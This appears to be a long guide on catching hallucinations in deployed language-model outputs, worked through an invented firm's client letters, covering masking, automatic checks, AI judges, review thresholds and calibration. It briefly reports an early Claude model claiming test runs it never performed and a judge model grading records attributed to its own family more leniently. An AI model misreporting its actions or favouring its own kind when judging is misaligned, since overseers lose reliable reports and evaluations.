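In a restricted format, the software controls which tokens the model can write at all. Before picking the next token, it can set the probability of each forbidden one to zero and scale up the rest so that they add up to 100%:

new probability = old probability / total probability of the allowed tokens

Token masking, also known as constrained decoding, limits which tokens the model can write next. The rule can be a grammar, for example one that allows only digits after the label "notice period", or a list of approved values. The software updates the set of allowed tokens after each token the model writes.

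Suppose the invented firm has three contracts with a client, numbered 2041, 2047 and 3310. A letter concerns contract 3310, and the mask allows only these three numbers. Each token is a pair of digits. To make the effect easy to see, the model in this example is much less certain than it would be with the right contract in its input.

For the first pair, the model gives 70% to "20", 20% to "33" and 10% to pairs that don't begin any of the three numbers. The mask removes those other pairs, which raises "20" to 70/90, or 78%, and "33" to 22%. If the software picks "20", the model then gives 50% to "14", 25% to "47", 20% to "41" and 5% to other pairs. Only "47" and "41" complete a number on the list, so their chances rise to 56% and 44%. If the software picks "33", the model gives 95% to "10", which the mask raises to 100%.

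| Number in the letter | Without masking | With masking |
|---|---|---|
| 3310 (the right contract) | 19% | 22% |
| 2041 or 2047 (real, but the wrong contract) | 31.5% | 78% |
| A number not on the list | 49.5% | 0% |

With masking, every contract number the model writes is valid, but the right one appears only slightly more often than before. Most of the numbers that would have been invalid now belong to the wrong contract. These errors are worse because a simple look-up would have caught an invalid number, while another contract's number looks normal.

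Masking also distorts the model's probabilities. Of the three valid numbers, 3310 is the most likely at 19%, against 17.5% for 2047 and 14% for 2041. If the software compared whole numbers and picked in proportion to these figures, 3310 would come up 38% of the time (19/50.5). Masking reduces this to 22% because the software picks the first digits using the full probability of "20", even though more than half of what the model would write next is invalid.

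*Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery* tested whether GPT-5 could pick the right procedure codes from reports on brain tumour operations. Across five set-ups, GPT-5 produced 18.8 nonexistent codes and 15.6 real but misapplied codes per 100 reports. A list of approved codes would have blocked the nonexistent ones, but the model would then have written other codes in their place, some of them wrong. The misapplied codes also affected more reports, 13% against 6.2% for the nonexistent ones. The context GPT-5 received made a much larger difference than a list could have. The worst set-up produced 105 hallucinated codes and the best produced 2.

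A strict format can also push a model into answering when it should decline. OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts and measured how often its models answered anyway. GPT-5.2 answered 54% of the time when the prompt was lenient about the form of the answer, and 88.8% of the time when the prompt had strict requirements such as "Only output an integer". GPT-5.1 answered about 34% of the time either way, so the effect depends on the model.

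These requirements were only instructions, so GPT-5.2 could still violate them. It could not have declined to answer under a mask that allowed only digits. Every restricted field therefore needs a permitted value such as "not stated", and the deployer should check that the model uses it when the information is missing. Letting the model reason in free text first and masking only the final value also helps, because a mask over the whole answer prevents the model from writing out its reasoning.

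If the software already has a record of which contract a letter concerns, it can cut the list of approved numbers to one, and then there is no reason to have the model write the number.

### Fixed text and database values

The strictest rule prevents the model from writing a particular sentence or value at all. For example, a firm's lawyers write the sentence "Your contract requires [number] days' notice in writing" once, and software fills in the number from the contract database. The number in a letter is then certain to match the one in the database.

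*Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a system for hospitals in Taiwan that drafts the notes nurses pass on at the end of a shift. In early tests, the model sometimes gave an average body temperature that was not in the patient's record. The developers rewrote the prompts to forbid new values and required a nurse to confirm each note, but they still judged the risk unacceptable. So they stopped using the model for vital signs and displayed the recorded values directly. They kept it for picking out important findings from radiology and examination reports, where it seemed more reliable.

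When the text around a number has to vary, software can compare the model's numbers with the input instead. The hospital monitoring system mentioned earlier rejects any text that contains a number it cannot trace to the data the model received. Its developers note that this check limits invention but not misinterpretation, since a model can copy a heart rate correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

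Fixed values also have weaknesses. If a clerk typed 30 into the database where the contract has 60, every letter about that contract will repeat the error. The software may pick the wrong record for a client with several contracts. The model can also contradict a correct value in the next sentence, for example by following "60 days' notice" with "so you can leave at the end of this month". Fixed text suits only requests that someone foresaw, so a client with an unusual question gets either a standard sentence that doesn't answer it or a letter that a person has to write.

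In the invented firm, the software was already supplying the contract when the labellers found 500 false drafts a month. Suppose 230 of these misstate a date, sum or notice period that the firm also holds in its database. Fixed sentences filled with database values correct 200 of them. In the other 30, the record is wrong or the software chooses the wrong contract. Some older contracts have no database entry, so another 400 letters a month now have a gap, which costs £2,000 to fill. Preventing the 200 errors saves £40,000 if they were of average severity.

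This leaves 300 false letters a month, or 3%, still three times the firm's limit. In 270 of them, the error is in the sentences the model writes freely, such as an explanation of an exception or advice on what the client should do next.

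## Automatic checks before an output is released

The hypothetical firm drafts 10,000 letters a month, and 300 of them still contain false content despite its generation-time rules. An automatic check is software that examines a finished draft and either releases it or flags it. The software can compare the draft with a database, a source passage, a second model's assessment or other drafts from the same model. Comparing with a database is the most dependable method, but it covers the fewest kinds of error.

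### Exact checks

An exact check uses a lookup or a calculation, without a language model. To check a legal citation, the software extracts the case name and number from the draft and searches a court database. For a cited research paper, it looks up the identifier and compares the registered title and authors with those in the draft. For computer code, it looks up the name of each software package in the public registry that supplies it.

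Comparing a citation's details with the source's record matters because a model can attach a real identifier to an invented title. Even a perfect match proves only that the source exists. For a software package, that is little evidence of safety, because anyone can publish one. An attacker can register a package name that models often invent and fill the package with malicious code. Checking against a list of packages that the organisation has approved is safer.

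Software can also list every number in a draft, convert "sixty days" and "60 days" to the same form, and search the source for each one. It can redo the arithmetic too. If a letter says that 60 days' notice given on 3 March ends on 1 April, the software counts the days and gets 2 May. If the letter gives £205 as the total of charges of £120, £45 and £30, the software adds them and gets £195.

These checks can pass false statements and reject true ones. If a letter uses the figure "30 days" incorrectly, a search for the number may still find it in the contract, where it appears only as the deadline for paying invoices. A letter that correctly says a client owes "two more payments" may fail because the contract never uses the number two.

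An exact check can also compare a model's claims about its actions with a log of what it did. Anthropic describes a session in which an early version of Claude Mythos 5.1 wrote two strategies for the computer opponent in a browser game. The model reported that in its runs the second version "wins decisively", but it had no way to run code. The claim looks normal to someone who sees only the text, but the log contains no matching run.

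### Support checks

Most of the firm's remaining errors are in explanations and advice, where there is no single number or name to look up. A support check tests whether a passage backs up a claim. Developers train a model, often a small one, on pairs of passages and claims labelled as supported, contradicted or neither. The model gives a probability for each label. If the contract allows the client to leave "on 60 days' written notice", the model should give a high probability of contradiction for the claim "you must give 30 days' notice" and a high probability of neither for "you can cancel free of charge".

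To check a whole letter, the software splits it into claims, finds the most relevant passage for each and combines the results. Because false alarms add up across claims, a check that wrongly flags 2% of sound claims will flag about 18% of sound letters with ten claims each (1 − 0.98^10), if the mistakes are independent. To keep false alarms at 5% of such letters, it can wrongly flag only about 0.5% of claims.

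*HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested four support checkers on reviews of scientific papers. A language model altered some sentences in human-written reviews from machine-learning conferences, for instance by changing a number or inventing a comparison. A keyword search supplied the checkers with passages from the reviewed paper. On whole reviews, all four checkers were right 51% or 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On single sentences, the best checker, HHEM-2.1-Open, caught 63% of the altered ones but also flagged about 35% of the unaltered ones.

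Lin and colleagues explain that the checkers were trained on short, general texts, whereas checking a review requires combining evidence from distant parts of a long technical paper. Reviews also mix facts with opinions, and a checker must skip the opinions. A contract is shorter, but a checker will still confirm the wrong figure if it receives one clause without the later clause that changes it.

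Training on altered reviews helped far more than using a larger model. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on these reviews, and it judged 84% of whole reviews correctly. GPT-5.2, without this training, judged 58% correctly. A deployer with many labelled errors from its own work may therefore do better to train a small checker than to pay for a larger general model.

### A second model as judge

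An AI judge is a general language model that receives the draft, the source and written instructions, and returns a verdict or a score. Unlike a support checker, it can also check whether a letter leaves something out or draws the wrong conclusion from correct facts.

How well a judge works depends partly on what its instructions ask for. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, after verifying that a reviewer could detect each one. In one type of error, the abstract gave a speed-up of 2.5 times while the results still gave the true figure of 2.25. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, then reviewed the papers. An error counted as detected only if the review identified both its location and what was wrong.

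When instructed to write an ordinary review, the models detected 12.1% of the errors. Alharbi then added a sentence telling them to compare the abstract's numbers with the results and the claims about figures with the figures themselves. Detection rose to 22.2%. The audit did not measure false alarms, so part of the gain may have come from the models raising more objections of every kind.

Detection rates varied widely by type of error. With the ordinary instructions, Pixtral caught about 70% of invalid statistical claims, such as calling a result significant when the stated p-value was 0.08. Qwen caught at most 3% of the contradictory numbers, many of which ordinary software could find by comparing the abstract with the tables. Neither model caught any reversed trends.

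Models used as judges can also hallucinate. Half of the reviews that the models wrote without access to the figures described the figures anyway. Their overall scores could not replace specific checks, because both models gave an average of at least 7 out of 10 to papers that human reviewers had clearly rejected and scored 3.4 on average.

A judge may approve a wrong answer even when it has the right one. In *CLExEval*, Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026) collected 142 answers that doctors had scored as clear failures, all about rare medical cases. They gave each judge the case, the model's answer, the scoring rules and the correct diagnosis, and counted a score of at least 0.75 out of 1 as approval.

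| Judge | Share of failures approved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 56.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.7% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical model | 100% |

In one case, the reasoning in the answer contained signs of the correct diagnosis, a blockage at the outlet of the stomach, but the conclusion named a blockage further down. Automated judges gave the answer full marks. Showing the judge only the text that the client will receive might prevent this kind of mistake. The set contained no good answers, so the experiment did not measure how often these judges would reject one. All four judges are also old or small models.

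*Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (Hussain, Malin and colleagues, 2026) used a more realistic collection of 4,418 replies from mental-health chatbots. Three people from different groups, such as clinicians, patients and carers, labelled each reply, and a senior expert settled disagreements. Only 87 replies (1.97%) contained a hallucination. The paper illustrates the problem with a reply that recommends "Anxiolyze-500", an invented drug.

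In one study, GPT-4o-mini missed 90.7% of the hallucinations when used as a judge. The researchers instead ask a model narrower questions that they developed with experts in the field, such as whether the reply contradicts itself, names something that seems invented or uses an unprofessional tone. The model gives a score for each question, and a conventional classifier learns from labelled replies how much weight to give each score.

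| Method | Detection rate | Share of flags that were right | Make-up of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 as judge | 7.6% | 10.7% | mostly sound replies |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 9.3% | 100% | about half false |
| GPT-5 as judge | 15.4% | 14.6% | mostly sound replies |
| Classifier using simple text statistics | 64.4% | 69.1% | about half false |
| Classifier using expert-informed questions | 67.3% | 76.7% | about half false |

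The detection rates are roughly comparable because they depend only on the false replies. A flag is far more likely to be right when half of the replies are false, so the shares of correct flags are not comparable.

The expert-informed method caught more than four times as many hallucinations as GPT-5 did, but a classifier that used only stylistic features such as length, punctuation and hedging words did almost as well. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from training on labelled replies, and only a little from the experts' questions. A classifier that relies on style may stop working when the chatbot's style changes.

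The judges were better at detecting omissions. GPT-5 caught 72% of replies that left out something critical, such as a crisis line for a user with thoughts of self-harm, but only 24% of its omission flags were correct.

The newest judge in these studies is GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which Lin and colleagues tested on the altered reviews. On whole reviews, it caught 89% of the altered ones but also flagged about 73% of the unaltered ones. On single sentences, it caught 73% and wrongly flagged about 16%, so a deployer should probably have a judge check one claim at a time. These results do not cover the leading models of late 2026, which may be much better judges. A deployer can test a newer model by planting errors in its own documents, as Alharbi did, and counting both the errors caught and the false alarms.

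### Disagreement among repeated answers

In a consistency check, software sends the model the same request several times and measures how far the answers agree. A model is more likely to repeat an answer if it has learned the fact well than if it is guessing. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the same birthday three times, it gave three different dates. SelfCheckGPT, one such method, compares each sentence of a draft with the other answers. It needs no source document, so it can check answers that a model gives from memory.

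A consistency check cannot catch a mistake that the model makes every time. Suppose the firm's software has fetched a client's previous contract, so the model wrongly writes "30 days" with a probability of 95%. If the first draft says 30 days, four further drafts would all agree with it about 81% of the time (0.95^4). The firm would usually miss the error despite paying for five drafts instead of one.

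The method also struggles when there are many good ways to answer. For example, two sound replies to a distressed user can differ completely. In Hussain and colleagues' test, SelfCheckGPT caught 17.2% of the hallucinations and wrongly flagged about 13% of the sound replies, little better than flagging at random. Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *HalluClean*, ran SelfCheckGPT with GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, on question answering. It classified only 43.8% of the answers correctly, which is worse than random guessing.

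Repeating a question works better for short factual answers, where disagreement is easy to recognise. Kalai and colleagues tested a rule of declining to answer when two answers differ. It raised the scores of all four models they tested when the scoring deducted a point for a wrong answer. The firm could therefore ask the model several times for the notice period alone and compare the numbers instead of whole letters.

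### Why most flags are wrong

The invented firm combines several methods into one check, which catches 60% of the false letters and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. The table shows the results for a month's letters.

| | False letters | Sound letters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 485 | 665 |
| Released | 120 | 9,215 | 9,335 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 665 flags, or 27%, are right. The firm has 32 sound letters for every false one, so a small percentage of the sound letters outnumbers a large percentage of the false ones. In general,

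share of flags that are right = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

where *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false alarm rate and *p* the share of letters that are false before the check. This share is the base rate.

As drafts improve, a smaller share of the check's flags are correct. With the original model, 8% of the drafts were false, and the same check would have flagged 480 false letters and 460 sound ones, so 51% of the flags would have been correct. If the firm reduced the share of false drafts to 1%, the check would work as well as before, but only 11% of its flags would be correct because there would be fewer false letters to find.

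The 120 false letters that pass the check are a more serious problem. They would exceed the firm's limit of 100 a month even if people corrected every flagged letter.

A smaller share of a method's flags will be right in real use than in a balanced test if hallucinations are rarer there. In Hussain and colleagues' balanced test, about 77% of the expert-informed method's flags were right, and the method wrongly flagged about 20% of the sound replies. At the real hallucination rate of 1.97%, 10,000 replies would produce about 133 correct flags and 2,000 wrong ones, so only about 6% of the flags would be right.

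Lin and colleagues' tests of a trained Qwen3-32B checker show a similar difference. When half of the reviews contained planted errors, 96% of its flags were right. They also tried a version of the checker on 1,161 unaltered reviews, in which people had found 20 hallucinations. It caught all 20, with a false alarm rate of 22.1%. If each hallucination was in a different review, the checker also flagged about 252 sound reviews, and only about 7% of its flags were right. Twenty cases are too few to establish a perfect detection rate, since a checker that misses 14% of errors would still catch all 20 about one time in twenty. Lin and colleagues separately inspected 200 flags from a larger set of reviews and traced some false alarms to reviewers who had quoted an exaggerated claim from the paper under review.

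### Moving the threshold

Most checks produce a score, and the deployer sets the minimum score for release. The next table gives invented results for four thresholds at the firm, which currently uses 0.85.

| Release threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Letters flagged | Flags that are right | False letters released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 30% | 1% | 187 | 48% | 210 |
| 0.85 | 60% | 5% | 665 | 27% | 120 |
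| 0.90 | 70% | 9% | 1,083 | 19% | 90 |
| 0.95 | 85% | 20% | 2,195 | 12% | 45 |

Raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.90 flags another 30 false letters and 388 correct ones. At £200 per false letter, the firm would save at most £6,000, so the change is worthwhile only if reviewing each of the 418 extra letters costs less than about £14. The change would also reduce the number of false letters released without review to 90. To keep the total released within the limit of 100, reviewers would have to catch at least 200 of the 210 false letters flagged.

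Two judges can also differ mainly in how readily they flag text. On whole reviews in Lin and colleagues' test, Llama-3.3-70B caught 22% of the altered ones and wrongly flagged about 8% of the rest, while GPT-5.2 caught 89% and wrongly flagged 73%. Their scores on the Matthews correlation, which accounts for both kinds of mistake and gives 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect results, were nearly the same, at 0.20 and 0.21. Deployers therefore need a judge's false alarm rate as well as its detection rate to assess it.

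A threshold can't separate false drafts from sound ones if the judge gives both the same score. Hussain and colleagues had the judges rate the severity of errors from 1 to 10 and tried every cut-off from 2 to 9. The most sensitive cut-off, 2, worked best, but GPT-4o-mini still missed 90.7% of the hallucinations, evidently because it had given most of them the lowest possible rating.

### Blind spots that the writer and the judge share

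A judge model may miss an error for the same reason the first model made it. Both were trained on much of the same text, so both may assign a high probability to the same misconception. If the software gives both models the client's previous contract, the judge will confirm that contract's outdated notice period.

Using models from different companies does not guarantee independent opinions. Hussain and colleagues had GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash score the mental-health replies separately. They measured the results with F1, which combines the detection rate *d* with the share of flags that are right, *r*:

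F1 = 2 × d × r / (d + r)

A perfect check scores 1. A majority vote of the three models scored 0.37, while a classifier trained on the models' scores reached 0.73. The models' scores therefore contained useful information that voting lost. A majority vote also misses any false reply that most of the models overlook.

Some judges also favour text attributed to their own model. Anthropic tested this by having Claude Mythos 5.1 grade records of unacceptable behaviour, such as misleading output, and attributing them in some cases to Claude and in others to another leading model. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient towards records attributed to Claude by 0.1 points out of 10. It was the first model since Claude Opus 4.7 to show this bias clearly.

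A bias that small would change the verdict only on drafts very close to the threshold, and a deployer can reduce it further by not telling the judge which model wrote the draft. But the experiment measured only the effect of the label, because the record was the same in both cases. It did not measure how often a judge misses factual errors that it would have made itself, which could be a much bigger problem.

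Exact checks avoid these blind spots because they do not depend on what any model has learned. For example, a court database has no entry for an invented case, however plausible its name. But an exact check can still miss an error if it uses the same faulty record as the writer, such as a mistyped notice period in the firm's contract database.

### What happens after a flag

Once a check has flagged a draft, the software can withhold it, attach a warning, ask for a new draft, correct the error or send the draft to a person. Deployers can buy systems, usually called guardrails, that combine checks with these responses. AWS's *GENSEC02-BP01 Implement guardrails to mitigate harmful or incorrect model responses* describes the options in Amazon's products: blocking words and topics, searching for personal data and checking whether an answer rests on the supplied sources. Only the last would help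 with a wrong notice period. AWS advises deployers to decide beforehand what should happen after a flag. It gives no detection or false alarm rates, so buyers have to measure them.

Withholding the draft is safest when a missing answer does little harm. A warning is less disruptive but could mislead the firm's clients. It would appear on 485 accurate letters and be missing from 120 false ones, which clients might trust more because they carry no warning.

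Asking for a new draft works if the error was random. If the firm redrafted all 665 flagged letters and 3% of the new drafts were false, there would be about 20 false letters, and the check would miss eight of them. But if the original errors had a lasting cause, such as the wrong contract, the new drafts of all 180 false letters could also be false. If each had a 40% chance of passing the check, 72 would pass on the first attempt and about 141 within three attempts. The software should therefore limit the number of attempts and fetch the sources again before each one.

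Software can safely correct an error when it has worked out the right value itself, as with the total of £195. Having a model rewrite a false sentence is less reliable. Zhao and Zhang had GPT-3.5-turbo plan how to check an answer, carry out the plan and, if it found a hallucination, rewrite the answer. In question answering, this reduced the number of detected hallucinations by 72.5%, but only 25.5% of the hallucinated answers were close to the reference answer after rewriting. With DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model, the figures were 74.0% and 37.5%.

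Both measures are imperfect, because another language model counted the remaining hallucinations and a correct answer in unusual words could fail the comparison with the reference. Still, the gap suggests that removing a false claim is easier than replacing it with the right one. A rewritten letter that passes the check may still give the client the wrong advice.

The hypothetical firm therefore sends all 665 flagged letters to human reviewers. For each letter, the software shows the sentence that caused the flag and the passage it was compared with, so the reviewer can start from the suspected error.

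## Deciding which outputs a person reviews

In the invented example, the firm sends its 665 flagged letters to reviewers and releases the other 9,335 unread. It could instead have people read every letter, every letter of a risky type, or a random selection. Suppose a review costs £6 in staff time and reviewers catch half of the false letters they see.

### Everything, by type, by score or at random

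The table compares these choices over a month, with an average loss of £200 per false letter as before. For the second row, suppose that 500 of the letters set a deadline, 16 of these are false, and each of the 16 would cost £2,000.

| Letters reviewed | Number | Cost of review | False letters caught | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | £60,000 | 150 | £30,000 |
| Those that set a deadline | 500 | £3,000 | 8 | £16,000 |
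| Those the automatic check flags | 665 | £3,990 | 90 | £18,000 |
| A random selection | 665 | £3,990 | 10 | £2,000 |

Reviewing everything catches the most errors, but here it costs twice as much as it saves. It suits small volumes and work in which a single error could be ruinous. A rule based on the type of letter is easy to explain and applies however confident the model is, but it misses errors in letters nobody considered risky. Selecting letters by risk score finds nine times as many errors as selecting the same number at random, but only if the score predicts errors well. Random selection catches few errors but shows how often each kind of letter is wrong. The firm can combine these methods by reviewing all deadline letters, all letters flagged by the risk score, and a random sample of the rest.

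Reviewing a letter before release can prevent the loss, but the client has to wait. An audit after release delays nobody, and the firm can still write to the client if it finds the error in time. A client who has the wrong notice period may not act on it for weeks, whereas a payment to the wrong account may be gone within the hour. Audits are therefore best for measuring error rates and for catching mistakes that the firm can still put right.

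### When a review pays for itself

Let *p* be the chance that an output is false, *L* the loss if it reaches the user, *d* the reviewer's detection rate and *c* the cost of a review. Without review, the expected loss is p × L. With review, it falls to p × (1 − d) × L, but the firm also pays c. Review is therefore worth its cost when

p × d × L > c, or p > c / (d × L)

If a review costs £6, an error causes a loss of £1,000 and reviewers catch half of the errors, the threshold for review is 1.2%. If they catch only a quarter, it rises to 2.4%, because each review prevents less harm.

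About 1.3% of the firm's unflagged letters are false (120 of 9,335). If each error cost £1,000 and reviewers caught half of them, reading all these letters would cost £56,000 and avoid £60,000 in losses. If they caught only a quarter, it would avoid £30,000. At the firm's actual average loss of £200 per error, reading pays only when more than 6% of letters are false, so most unflagged letters are not worth reading. For deadline letters, where an error costs £2,000, the threshold is 0.6%.

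The formula also helps to set the check's release threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.90 flags 418 more letters, of which 30 (7.2%) are false. That is above the break-even rate of 6%, so reviewing them saves slightly more than it costs. Raising it further to 0.95 flags another 1,112 letters, but only 4% of these are false, so reviewing them costs more than it saves.

When many outputs have similar scores, a small change in those scores can greatly change how many outputs a person reviews. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) applies the rule assuming that reviewers make no mistakes and that a review costs a tenth as much as an error, so the software releases answers that score at least 0.9 without review. In one experiment on mathematics questions, the model's highest score dropped from 0.900015 to 0.899516, and the share of answers released fell from 73% to zero.

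### Releasing the surest outputs

In selective prediction, software ranks outputs by a confidence score, releases the highest-scoring ones and sends the rest to people. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who worked out in 1970 how to balance errors against rejected cases. The share of outputs released is called coverage. A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among released outputs against coverage. The error rate falls as coverage is reduced if the confidence score is good, and stays flat if the score is useless.

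In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, Li (2026) trained a model to read clinical trial reports and classify whether a treatment had significantly raised an outcome, significantly lowered it or made no significant difference. The table gives three points on the curve for 1,218 test questions.

| Answers released, surest first | Errors among them | Error rate |
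|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89 | 7.3% |
| 80% | 25 | 2.6% |
| 35% | 0 | 0% |

The least confident 20% of answers contained 64 of the 89 errors, so a reviewer who read only those would find about one answer in four wrong. The most confident 35% (427 answers) contained no errors, but by the rule of three their true error rate could still be as high as about 0.7%.

### Calibrated scores

A good ranking is enough to decide which letters to review first, but the formula for when a review is worthwhile also requires an accurate probability. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the outputs are right, so about 90% of answers scored 90% are correct. Li's model came close. The 966 answers it scored above 93% had an average score of 98.4%, and 97.4% of them were right.

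A model can rank its answers usefully and still be badly calibrated. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open geometry problems it thought it had at least an even chance of solving, and to give a probability for each. Across 87 valid problems, the average probability it gave was 62%, but it solved only nine (10%). It solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more and 5 of the other 70. Nine successes are few, but they suggest that the ratings were useful for choosing problems, even though they were far too high to use as probabilities.

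A model's stated confidence is the easiest score to get, but it is often misleading. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions. They measured each model's Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Five models did worse than they would have by guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence each time. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models in the test.

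Some models state almost the same confidence in every answer. When models checked hardware designs for *RTLReviewBench* (2026), Gemma 4 reported full confidence on 224 of 228 designs. Models whose answers were as brief as Gemma 4's were wrong a sixth to a third of the time.

Letting the model decide when to escalate to a person has the same weakness. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) estimated several models' confidence in their own accuracy and the confidence threshold above which each acted alone. Four models were overconfident in most conditions, and two were underconfident in most. The thresholds ranged from 53% to over 100%, and a model with a threshold over 100% would escalate even an answer it rated as certain. A deployer should therefore set the threshold in software.

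Other signals, such as agreement among repeated answers, can replace stated confidence. Răduță and colleagues compute confidence from the source document, and give an amount a higher score if it appears there next to the expected label. The firm can calibrate any signal by grouping several hundred labelled letters by score and counting the false ones in each group.

### What conformal methods guarantee

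Conformal methods use labelled examples to choose a threshold that keeps the average error below a target. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, used one to flag sentences in medical summaries for clinicians. They took *n* summaries with labelled hallucinations and, for each possible threshold, counted the summaries with at least one unflagged hallucination, or "misses". They then chose the threshold with the fewest flags that satisfied

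(misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target

Adding 1 counts the next summary as a miss. With 199 labelled summaries, the threshold may allow up to 29 misses at a target of 15%, but only one at a target of 1%.

The guarantee is that, on average, the chance of an unflagged hallucination in a new summary is no higher than the target. This holds even if the score is poor, but the software then flags more sentences. When Bedi and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, as the scorer, the software had to flag every sentence in both collections where they tried it. With GPT-5-mini and a target of 15%, it flagged 8% to 24% of sentences across five collections and caught 83% to 95% of the hallucinations. Between 5.7% and 12.8% of the summaries still contained an unflagged hallucination. Meeting the same target by withholding whole summaries would have meant rejecting 28% to 84% of them.

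The guarantee assumes that new documents come from the same population as the labelled ones. It also holds only on average, so the miss rate can be far above the target for a rare type of document. It covers only what the labels count as errors. GPT-5 supplied those labels, but the flags also caught 88% of the hallucinated sentences that clinicians identified in 46 documents.

No method can meet a strict target without withholding enough outputs. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum:

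share withheld ≥ (error rate − target) / (1 − target)

To cut false letters from 3% to 1%, the firm would have to hold back at least 2% of its letters, about 200, even with a score that flagged only false ones. Its actual check has to hold back 1,083. Kotte also applied existing thresholds to new datasets where the model's error rate was above the target, and the released outputs missed the target in 14 of 16 cases.

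### Routing clinical audits to reviewers

Two models with the same accuracy can need very different amounts of review. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, gave 16 AI systems 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated its confidence, and verdicts with confidence below a threshold went to review. The researchers chose the thresholds on half of the cases and tested them on the other half. A system passed if the researchers could be 95% confident that at least 76% of final verdicts would be right.

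| System | Right without review | Sent to review | Right after review (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% (did not pass) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90% |

Sonnet 5 needed less review than GPT-5.4 because its confidence values better separated right verdicts from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and no threshold short of reviewing everything met the requirement. GLM-5.2's estimate was just above 76%, but the difference could be due to chance.

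No clinician reviewed these cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90% of reviewed verdicts would be correct, and calculated how far that figure could fall before a system failed. Sonnet 5 would still pass at 68%, but GPT-5.4 would need about 81%. The results are good evidence about the models' confidence, but not about how well people would review their verdicts.

### Confident errors that never reach a person

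A low average error rate among released outputs can hide a group of outputs that are mostly wrong. *DelistBench* (2026) tested models on filling in a database of corporate events. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, the software released 72.7% of the records without review, and 3.7% of these were wrong. Most of the released records correctly reported that there was no event. Across the models tested, the software released few records of actual events, and 44% to 71% of those were wrong.

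The firm has a similar problem when its software fetches a client's previous contract instead of the current one. The letter gets a perfect score because every claim matches the document, even if the claims are out of date. Reducing these errors requires a separate rule, such as having a reviewer check every letter to a client with more than one contract.

### Queues longer than reviewers can handle

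If the firm's reviewers can read 35 letters a day, or 735 in a month of 21 working days, they can keep up with 665 flagged letters. At a release threshold of 0.90, the check would flag 1,083, leaving 348 unreviewed at the end of the month. Clients would get their letters late, or reviewers would rush and catch fewer errors.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adds the cost of waiting to the rule. Its software sends an answer to an expert only if the expected loss from releasing it exceeds the cost of the review plus the cost of delaying later cases, so the threshold rises as the queue grows. If each extra review caused £2 of delay, the firm's threshold would rise from 6% to 8%. The 418 extra letters, of which 7.2% are false, would no longer be worth reviewing, and the firm would stay at 0.85.

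In Saketos and colleagues' model, the software releases answers unreviewed when the queue is full. That would be a bad default for letters with deadlines, which should wait or go to someone else. The model also assumes that experts are always right, however long they have been working. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) instead lets reviewers' accuracy change with how much they have already read, and limits their workload.

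### Thresholds after a model update

A threshold chosen for one model may be wrong for the next, even if the new model is better. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compared six small models that decide when software should offer help. The threshold that kept false alarms at 2% differed more than threefold between them. Updating a model that judges drafts can cause the same problem, because the same drafts then get different scores.

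If the firm's developer updates the checking model and the number of flagged letters drops from 665 to 300, the drafts may have improved, or the new version may give higher scores to drafts of the same quality. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that an update can break individual cases even when it raises average accuracy, and that no single signal predicts which ones. Chatrath and colleagues therefore require a fresh test after any material change to the system. If only the cost of review or the target changes, the firm can recalculate the threshold from its existing results.

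### Sampling the letters nobody flagged

If people read only flagged letters, the firm never learns how many errors the check misses. If careful labelling finds 180 false letters among the flagged ones, the check may have caught 60% of all false letters and missed 120, or caught 30% and missed 420. The firm can't tell which from the flagged letters alone.

Saketos and colleagues point out that software that learns from reviewers' corrections gets no feedback on the answers it releases without review. If a few early reviews make a confidence level look safer than it is, the software stops sending answers at that level to experts and never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Their method assumes the worst about each level until enough reviews have come in.

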